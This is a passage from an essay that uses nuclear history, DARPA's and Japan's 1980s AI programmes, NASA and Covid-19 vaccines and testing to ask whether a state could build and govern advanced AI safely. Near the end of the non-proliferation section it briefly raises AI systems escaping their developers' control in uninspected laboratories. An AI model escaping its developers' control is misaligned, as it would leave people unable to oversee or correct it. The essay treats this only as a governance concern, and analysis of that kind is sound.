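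The most dangerous incident may have come during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Participants gave differing accounts many years later, so historians are unsure how close the captain came to firing.

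Defenders of the nuclear record can say that the checks worked every time, and that nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authority in 81 years. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. Suppose that the chance of such a launch had been 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would then be

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44,

or nearly one half. With a yearly risk of 3 per cent it would still be about 8 per cent. The clean record is good evidence against a very high risk, but it's compatible with a risk that few people would accept for another century.

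At the start of 2026, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), an annual survey by a research institute in Stockholm. Those missiles could be launched within minutes of an order. The US president can give that order without anyone else's agreement. Officers must check that the order is genuine and may refuse it if it is illegal, but not because they think it is unwise.

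Civilian command therefore dates from August 1945 and has held since, apart from Eisenhower's exception. It does little to stop a legitimate leader from ordering a strike based on false information. In 1983 the safeguard was an officer who distrusted his instruments, the kind of human check that Aschenbrenner relies on.

### Spies, rivals and inspectors

The Manhattan Project failed to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about the same design, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rough sketches.

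On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. That summer the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. Historians usually credit the spies with saving the Soviet programme only a year or two, because it had excellent physicists of its own and struggled mainly to find and process enough uranium. If so, perfect security at Los Alamos would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

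Strict secrecy also encouraged Britain to build a bomb. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented the United States from sharing its nuclear knowledge, even with Britain. The British government started its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

American officials had meanwhile tried to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts that the two groups saw "no prospect of security" in inspection alone, because the inspectors would be policing rival nations. Under the plan, any national uranium plant would be a violation, so inspectors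 would not have to work out what it was for.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Either order would have left one side exposed during the transition, the same problem of trust that Katzke and Futerman describe in an AI race. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb, so a more generous American offer might have failed too. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

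Governments took another 22 years to agree on something more modest, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and all of them could have peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that countries without weapons keep their promises. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors count and weigh it, put seals and cameras on it, and compare what has entered a plant with what has left, and any shortfall has to be explained.

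This system was good at checking governments' declarations but poor at finding undeclared work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Since 1997 the agency has offered a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for such work, but governments can decline it.

Iran has shown another limit. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors visited them almost every day and knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By November 2026 they could not say where it was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At that enrichment the stock contains about

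440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kilograms

of the explosive type of uranium, uranium-235. The agency's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms, so with further enrichment there would be enough for about ten. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspection had given the world remarkably exact knowledge of the stockpile, but it depended on Iran letting inspectors in, and Iran stopped doing so after the attacks.

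Despite these failures, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In March 1963, when there were four, Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. SIPRI counts nine today. Supporters of state control often cite this comparison as their best evidence, but it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to governments.

States clearly deserve some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. American pressure helped to stop weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s, and American protection gave Japan and West Germany less reason to start their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success to the great powers, which made non-proliferation a core part of their foreign policy by protecting countries that complied and threatening those that did not. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026)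 also credits the treaty with a central role.

But forecasts like Kennedy's mostly counted the countries that could build a bomb, and many of these never wanted one. Others, such as Sweden, gave up the idea partly because of the expense and opposition at home. Treaty membership is also ambiguous evidence. Of the countries that first acquired nuclear weapons after 1970, only North Korea had previously joined the treaty, while India, Pakistan and South Africa had stayed out. This could be because the treaty restrained its members, or because governments that wanted a bomb declined to sign. Kennedy was warning of what could happen if policy failed, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome could mean either that policy succeeded or that the forecast was exaggerated. State action probably explains much of the gap, particularly among rich American allies that had the ability and a reason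 to build a bomb.

The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but it is under strain. Its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, and the conference president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegate blamed Iran, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five recognised nuclear powers for their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Negotiators had already dropped from the draft a reference to human control over nuclear weapons.

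Early efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading failed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first US test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought the spread under partial control in 1970, 25 years after the US test, and that control still works in most of the world.

### Hanford, Mayak and Chernobyl

Warheads have mostly worked as their designers intended. The plants that made the material for them, and the power reactors that followed, have a worse record, for reasons that vary by case.

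Hanford kept producing plutonium until the late 1980s. It left about 55 million gallons of hazardous and radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO. The Energy Department assumes that 12 of the 43 tanks in three older groups are leaking. It estimates that cleaning up the whole site will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and that active work will last until 2086. The lower figure is more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, though most of the waste comes from the Cold War.

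Officials still do not know very precisely how much the Hanford cleanup will cost. The estimate rose from $107 billion in 2016 to between $323 billion and $677 billion in January 2019, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). In 2025 the lower end was $72 billion higher than in 2022 and the upper end was $44 billion lower, and the government had already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) concluded that the Energy Department needs more accurate costs and schedules for its major cleanup projects.

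But Hanford's managers did control its machinery. They got the plutonium they wanted and chose to put the waste in tanks and in the ground because they cared much more about production. In December 1949 they deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine, partly to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Hanford is therefore stronger evidence of weak governance than of technology behaving unexpectedly.

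On 29 September 1957, the cooling system of a waste tank failed at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium site in the Urals. Radioactive decay heated the waste until the liquid evaporated, and the dry chemicals that remained exploded with the force of perhaps 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Fallout contaminated about 20,000 square kilometres. Officials moved more than 10,000 people over the next two years, mostly without telling them why, and the Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. This secrecy made it harder for anyone outside the weapons programme to learn from the failure.

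Chernobyl is the clearest case of a plant that did the opposite of what its operators wanted. On 26 April 1986 the staff of reactor number four were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started. They let the reactor's power fall too low, then withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again. In this design the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the chain reaction, so when water turned to steam, the reaction sped up and produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite tips that briefly increased power in the lower part of the reactor as the rods went in. When the staff pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year.

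Soviet officials first blamed the Chernobyl accident on the operators, who had broken rules. But the reactor's designers, who worked for the ministry that also built Soviet nuclear weapons, had known about the problem with the control rods since tests at another power station in 1983. They had not made its danger clear to the staff. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers shifted much of the blame to the design and to the institutions that had tolerated it.

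Most reactors have run for decades without a serious accident, which suggests that states could usually control them. Still, a standard Soviet design kept a dangerous flaw until 1986, more than 40 years after the first reactors, even though some of the people who built it knew about the flaw. Engineers could then fix it because the physics was well understood.

### A builder that regulated itself

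American scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned in 1945 and 1946 against a bill that would have given the army a large role in running atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a commission of five civilians that owned the country's fissile material, the plants that made it and the government's reactors. The commission also produced the warheads. The Act made information about this work secret by default, and a joint committee of Congress supervised the commission.

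Congress gave the Commission a second job in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors. The Act required the Commission to encourage the industry and also to license its reactors and protect the public. The agency that urged electricity companies to build reactors therefore also decided whether those reactors were safe enough to license.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers said there was too little evidence that a breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission withheld their report and gave the company a construction permit. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

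The dispute over emergency cooling did the most to discredit the Commission. Small tests in Idaho around 1970 suggested that emergency water might not reach an overheating reactor core as engineers had predicted. The Commission held hearings on its cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, and experts from its own laboratories testified that the rules were not strict enough. Weinberg, who still ran Oak Ridge, recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the joint committee, told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg was out of the job by the end of 1973. A federal appeals court had also ruled in 1971 that the Commission was making a mockery of environmental law.

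In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, 20 years after giving it the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, giving critics the independent regulation they had sought. A separate agency took over research and weapons production and later became part of the Energy Department.

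Weapons plants kept the old arrangement for longer. At Hanford, the agency that ran the plant also judged its safety and, mostly in secret, its handling of waste. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. In 1989, about 45 years after Hanford started producing plutonium, the Energy Department signed a clean-up agreement with the EPA and Washington State that gave outside regulators real influence over the site.

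Building the technology gave the Commission knowledge that a regulator needed. Its own advisers doubted the Detroit reactor, and its laboratories found the problem with emergency cooling. This is good evidence that building helps a state govern. But the decisions belonged to officials whose success depended on building more reactors, and they could ignore or bury what the experts told them. A government AI project whose leaders had to win a race and also certify their own systems would be in the same position. Hastings-Woodhouse's binding safety board is meant to prevent this.

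Separating the jobs did not fully solve the problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission criticised the new regulator for paying more attention to licensing reactors than to their safety in operation. A state can also regulate a technology well without having built it. Finland bought two Soviet reactors for its Loviisa power station in the 1970s and insisted on a Western-style containment building, which the standard Soviet version lacked. Finland therefore regulated these reactors more strictly than the country that designed them, though the example of one small, rich country cannot settle the matter.

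### Whether non-proliferation could work for AI

The nuclear controls that worked best relied on physical facts. A stolen warhead is missing from storage, but a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that can be measured, unlike a training method. Bomb programmes were also easier to control because they needed large plants and had a single purpose.

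AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the strongest recent case against the nuclear model. It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but advanced chips meet it only for a while, since smugglers have already moved many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms may reduce the need for them.

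The article also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. The article recommends working through existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and adapting national regulators to AI.

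However, AI's value increases gradually with capability, which partly supports the case for limiting its spread. If a slightly worse system is noticeably less valuable, keeping rivals a year or two behind is useful even when nobody can keep them out for good. The article accepts that export controls can delay rivals. Its objection applies much more strongly to a permanent ban on spread than to keeping a temporary lead.

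Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation may still be the necessary foundation for governing AI. Their version would limit the most advanced development to a few states, set rules for how those states use it, and compensate everyone else with access to the benefits. For example, users abroad could query a model through an online service without holding its weights, much as countries without bombs receive help with nuclear power. Training a model takes far more computing power than using it, so governments would have fewer actors to watch at that stage, and a ledger of advanced chips could help track them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that courts can punish private developers much more easily than states.

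They also see export controls as more practical than a stricter agreement. Tracking goods across a border is less intrusive than inspecting a country's laboratories, and a state can impose export controls without its rival's consent. Powerful states like them because they preserve those states' advantage. Like the nuclear treaty, these controls divide the world into members and outsiders, and they need constant maintenance. The Cold War controls on exports to communist countries gave way to a weaker arrangement once the threat had faded.

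Whether this would be enough depends partly on whether the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. A small club might be fairly safe if developers learn to align one class of AI systems and gain little by going further. But if every more capable system keeps bringing a large advantage, members would keep racing and taking risks with each other.

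Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Countries banned biological weapons in 1972 partly because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban. The best counterexample is perhaps the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But both countries kept other missiles that could reach many of the same targets.

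The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt the United States and China, which have the most capable systems. It could slow the spread of advanced AI to other countries, but it would not require anyone to inspect the laboratories where a system was most likely to escape its developers' control. The owners of those laboratories would be checking their own work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

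## Whether success in one state programme predicts success in another

Even a perfect nuclear record would be evidence that a state could also build and control advanced AI only if ability in one field carries over to another. People usually support this premise by citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but both are famous because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample of state programmes.

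### The trouble with famous examples

The historian Alex Wellerstein once set up a daily alert for news stories that mentioned the Manhattan Project. In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), he reported that someone was calling for a new one every day. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) lists some of the things people wanted one for, including cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Hardly anyone asks for another War on Cancer, the research campaign that the US government began in 1971. Wellerstein thinks this is because cancer still kills so many people, though he adds that it may be unfair to call the campaign a failure.

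This is a selection effect, in which the way people choose their examples distorts the conclusion. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a government runs 20 large programmes over several decades, and an observer starts by giving two theories a 50 per cent probability each. In the first, ability carries over from one programme to another, and each programme has a 60 per cent chance of success. In the second, officials start afresh in every field, and each programme has a 30 per cent chance.

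Somebody then names two famous successes. If ability carries over, it is practically certain that at least two of the 20 programmes succeeded. If it does not, the chance is still

1 − 0.7²⁰ − 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ ≈ 0.992.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the carry-over theory a new probability of

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.992) ≈ 0.502.

The two successes have moved the observer from 50 per cent to 50.2 per cent. Suppose instead that the observer had picked two of the 20 programmes at random and found that both had succeeded. The probability would then be

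(0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.8.

Two failures picked at random would lower it to about 25 per cent. The same facts can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how someone selected them. This also applies to critics who quote only failures.

### How often large projects go as planned

A fairer method is to start from a long list of projects that includes the forgotten ones. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected results from more than 16,000 of them, including dams, motorways, computer systems and Olympic Games. His co-author Dan Gardner says in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that slightly under half came in on budget, and about 8.5 per cent came in both on budget and on time. Flyvbjerg reports in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* that 0.5 per cent met both targets and delivered the benefits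 their planners had promised.

An earlier study by Flyvbjerg and a colleague covered 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. ENR's *Study* reports that extra benefits did not make up for the extra costs, and that the projects with the largest overruns tended to have the largest shortfalls in benefits. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) adds that the pattern changed little over time. If experience carried over easily from one project to the next, later forecasts should have been better. But planners may also keep their forecasts optimistic on purpose to win approval.

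These figures compare projects with their own forecasts, so they do not measure whether the projects worked. The Manhattan Project cost many times its original estimate but still produced the atomic bomb. Flyvbjerg's figures therefore do little to show that a government could not build advanced AI, but they are a good reason to distrust its timetable. The timetable matters for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on keeping a lead of a few months and using part of it for safety work.

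### Two state programmes for machine intelligence

In the 1980s two governments funded large programmes to make machines intelligent. These programmes are a better guide than the Moon landing to what happens when a state tries to produce AI, and choosing them by subject rather than by outcome avoids some of the selection effect.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason. The ministry had a strong reputation, partly because it had helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones in memory chips a few years earlier. The engineers combined parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. The project lasted ten years, employed about 100 young engineers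 and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" (San José State University reproduces the article). It quoted the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as saying that critics had called the project reckless at the start and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

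The project's defenders say those critics misunderstood its goals. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was basic research for the benefit of the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The evidence is mixed. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist and one of the project's foreign evaluators, looked up what he had written about its aims ten years earlier. He had recorded a wish to do original research and raise Japan's prestige, which supports the defenders. But he had also recorded an "ultimate goal" of developing complete systems suitable for the major computer applications of the following decade, which the project did not achieve.

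Japan's Fifth Generation project left some useful results. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that engineers could design machines and software together on the basis of logic, and for the large gains in speed from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, for example in Europe, where companies and universities had previously had very little to do with each other.

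The American programme was partly a response to the Japanese one. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993 and spent just over $1 billion on it. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) gives the most thorough account. DARPA had already succeeded with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which Robert Kahn had helped to design before he conceived the Strategic Computing Initiative.

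Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better ways of making chips would lead to better chips, then to faster computers, then to AI software, and finally to machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not fund a programme described that way, so he promised products for each of the armed services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these as robotic vehicles for the army, a "pilot's associate" for the air force and battle management software for the navy.

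DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate before either was finished. Computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) had looked especially promising but were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition did much better, and by 1989 one system recognised a vocabulary of a thousand words with 94 per cent accuracy. The navy got two useful planning programs. Another program helped the army plan the movement of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990, and some people claim that it alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the decade.

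Roland and Shiman explain Strategic Computing's failure by comparing it with Apollo. The Moon landing needed more than seven million parts that worked together, but engineers already had those parts or could see how to make them. Strategic Computing had to connect parts that nobody had yet invented. By their count, managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the research, and none lasted long. Budget cuts in the mid-1980s made the work harder. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals. This seems right, because companies have since built self-driving cars and image-recognition software, using far more computing power and data than anyone had then.

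Believers in state capacity can fairly object that neither programme was a crash programme. Adjusted for inflation, Strategic Computing cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project, and the money was spread over a decade. But more money in 1983 would probably not have produced the missing ideas, and it could not have bought the computing power of 2020.

DARPA also helped the public forget Strategic Computing. In the late 1980s its managers quietly redirected the work towards very fast computers for science and engineering and stopped talking about machine intelligence. Congress never asked what had become of the original plan. DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a new office director withdrew the funding. Roland recalls the director reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against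 it.

### Measuring state capacity across countries

The best evidence that ability carries over comes from political scientists who compare whole countries. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, collected 21 indicators of how well states raise taxes, keep order and administer policy. Their data cover up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they assumed that each indicator depends on a hidden level of capacity:

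x = c + λy + e

Here x is a country's value on one indicator in one year, y is its hidden capacity, λ is how strongly that indicator depends on capacity, c is a constant and e is error. A computer searches for the values of y that best explain all the indicators together.

Hanson and Sigman also tried versions with two or three hidden levels, which would have allowed a country to be good at taxing and bad at administration. Only the version with one hidden level consistently gave stable results. Taxing, coercive and administrative ability rose and fell together so closely that the method could not separate them. The table gives the correlation between each of several indicators and the resulting score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always move together, and 0 that they are unrelated.

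| Indicator | Type of ability | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the bureaucracy | Administrative | 0.81 |
| State's monopoly on the use of force | Coercive | 0.74 |
| Ability to raise complex taxes | Taxing | 0.73 |
| Total tax revenue as a share of the economy | Taxing | 0.66 |
| Soldiers per 1,000 people | Coercive | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | Coercive | 0.03 |

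Numbers of soldiers and police are a poor guide, perhaps because weak governments recruit more of them when they feel threatened.

The score also predicts performance at tasks outside the index. Other researchers had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them. About 60 per cent came back, after an average of 228 days. Hanson and Sigman found that a country one point higher on their scale, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average, returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters and did so about 69 days faster, even after they allowed for national income. Collecting taxes and returning foreign mail are different tasks, but a government that is good at one seems likely to be good at the other.

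This result may be less reliable than it appears, because several of the indicators are experts' ratings, and an expert who knows that a country is rich and orderly may rate its tax office generously. Brambor and colleagues, in *The Lay of the Land*, also warn that scholars often infer capacity from the results of policy, and they argue that the different resources that contribute to capacity should be kept separate.

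A bigger limitation is that comparing countries cannot settle what one state can do in one field. The scale runs from states in civil war, such as Somalia, to the best-run countries in the world, and most of the correlation comes from that range. Similarly, across a whole town, people who run fast usually also jump far, because some people are young and fit and others are neither. Among Olympic decathletes, who are all young and fit, the 100 metres results are much less useful for predicting who will throw the javelin furthest. The states that might build superintelligence are all fairly capable already, so comparing them is more like comparing decathletes.

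The method also gives a country a single score for each year, so the United States gets the same score for everything it did in 1969. The tasks behind the score, such as collecting taxes and running a census, are old and well understood, and none involves inventing a technology or supervising a new one. Hanson and Sigman accept that states differ in what they do best, and they cite work on how capacity varies between agencies and regions within a country. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the carry-over premise. A state that can barely collect taxes will almost certainly not manage advanced AI safely, but among states that collect taxes well, the score does little to predict which ones will.

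### NASA after Apollo

Success in one state programme does not reliably carry over to another, even within the same organisation. NASA landed people on the Moon but misjudged the risks of its next spacecraft, the space shuttle. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching the night before, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

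The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA estimated risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also criticised how officials treated damage to the seals on earlier flights. The designers had not expected any damage, but officials took the safe landings of those flights as evidence that the seals had a margin of safety.

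NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers' estimate of the risk had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. On the engineers' estimate, it would have been about 39 per cent. Some people at NASA therefore understood the risk quite well, but the people who decided whether to launch used a different number. The board that investigated Columbia blamed the piece of foam that had damaged the wing, but also NASA's organisation and culture, which the Challenger inquiry had blamed too.

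Someone who believes that success in one programme predicts success in another might say that NASA had changed since Apollo. Its share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to less than 1 per cent in the mid-1980s, and the shuttle was supposed to be a cheap, routine service. Apollo also had serious failures, including a fire that killed three astronauts during a test in 1967. This defence is reasonable, but if NASA could lose so much of its ability in 17 years, the Moon landing is poor evidence of what the American government could do in the 2020s.

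### Vaccines and tests in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a sharper comparison, because one government tried several tasks in the same year against the same virus. In May 2020 the United States announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to produce vaccines. Officials backed several candidates using different technologies and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They risked losing money on vaccines that failed in order to save time. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous record for a new vaccine, against mumps, was about four years.

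The same government did badly at testing and containment. In early February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent state laboratories a test with a faulty component, and federal rules made it difficult for other laboratories to use their own tests until the end of the month. By then South Korea, which had found its first case at about the same time as the United States, had tested tens of thousands of people, while American laboratories had tested a few thousand. By the end of 2020 the United States had reported about 350,000 deaths and South Korea about 900, a death rate per person roughly 60 times as high in the United States.

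Experts had not expected this. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first among countries for epidemic preparedness. South Korea had the advantage of recent practice, since a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus had exposed its weaknesses and led it to reform its testing rules. Several other rich countries did about as badly as the United States.

The vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had a few companies to pay and clinical trials as a clear test of success. Containment needed thousands of local health departments to work together and hundreds of millions of people to change their daily lives for months. Nelson and Weinberg drew a similar distinction between the Moon landing and the problems of cities. Even Warp Speed did worse when its vaccines had to reach the public. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December,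 but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

After signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work on them. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug producer. Tens of thousands of people worked on the weapons, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The programme compares well with the Manhattan Project in organisation and secrecy.

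In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

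Some Soviet abilities carried over from nuclear weapons to biological ones, including the ability to gather specialists, build factories and keep them secret. The habit of concealing dangers carried over too. Officials hid the Sverdlovsk accident as they had hidden the one at Mayak, and by the time of the Chernobyl accident seven years later, the reactor's designers had not told its operators how dangerous its shutdown system was. If a state's strengths carry over to an AI project, its weaknesses probably will too.

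### What made the Manhattan Project work

Wellerstein is more interested in how the Manhattan Project harmed American democracy than in how to repeat it, but his account also explains why it succeeded. Fewer than a dozen people decided policy, and a mistaken fear of a German bomb justified almost any expense. The budget could therefore grow, without public argument, to five times the $400 million that Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had guessed.

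The Manhattan Project suited this kind of management because, although the science was new in 1939, most of the money went on engineering and construction. About 80 per cent of the spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4 per cent to the scientists at Los Alamos. The government could draw on the army, universities and large industrial firms, and Wellerstein thinks it needed all of them.

The Manhattan Project's managers also pursued five routes to the explosive material and four bomb designs at the same time, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020). The article draws on research by Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who found that experienced project managers react with distaste to how the bomb was built because it broke the rules of careful, phased control. Pursuing several options at once wastes money when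 the first one works, but it saves the project when that one fails.

These conditions help to explain why some later programmes did better than others.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Strategic Computing | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science mostly in place | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear test of success | Yes | No | Yes |
| Money available as costs grew | Yes | No, the budget was cut | Yes |
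| Several routes at once | Yes | In computer design, less so in AI software | Yes |
| Urgent threat | Yes | Partly, from Japan | Yes |

The table covers only three programmes, so it cannot show which conditions matter most. It does suggest that Warp Speed succeeded more because its problem resembled the Manhattan Project's than because the government had retained the knowledge to run such a project.

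Wellerstein thinks a new Manhattan Project would make sense only against an existential threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. Many people who want a state AI project believe they face such a threat. It would give a government reason to spend the money and accept the secrecy, but it would not supply the missing science.

### When ability is likely to carry over

Ability carries over most easily when the new task resembles the old one. A state that has built large rockets can probably build larger ones. DARPA had created the ARPANET before it started the Strategic Computing programme, but its experience in connecting computers did not produce the discoveries that the programme needed for reliable machine vision and expert systems.

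Success is also more likely to carry over when the same people run the next programme soon afterwards. NASA ran the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 to practise the docking and spacewalks that Apollo would need. It also borrowed General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the air force's Minuteman missile programme, to direct Apollo. Phillips brought many air force officers with him, along with their methods for keeping thousands of contractors on schedule. Ability that depends on people's experience declines when they retire, and nobody who managed Apollo in the 1960s is still available to run an AI project.

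Another condition is that bad news reaches the people in charge and can change their decision. Vaccine trials met this condition because outside boards monitored the results and a failed trial would have stopped a vaccine. The shuttle programme often did not, and the Soviet weapons laboratories hid bad news as a matter of policy. An AI project could copy the vaccine trials by giving outsiders its safety test results and the power to act on them, whatever the government's record in other fields.

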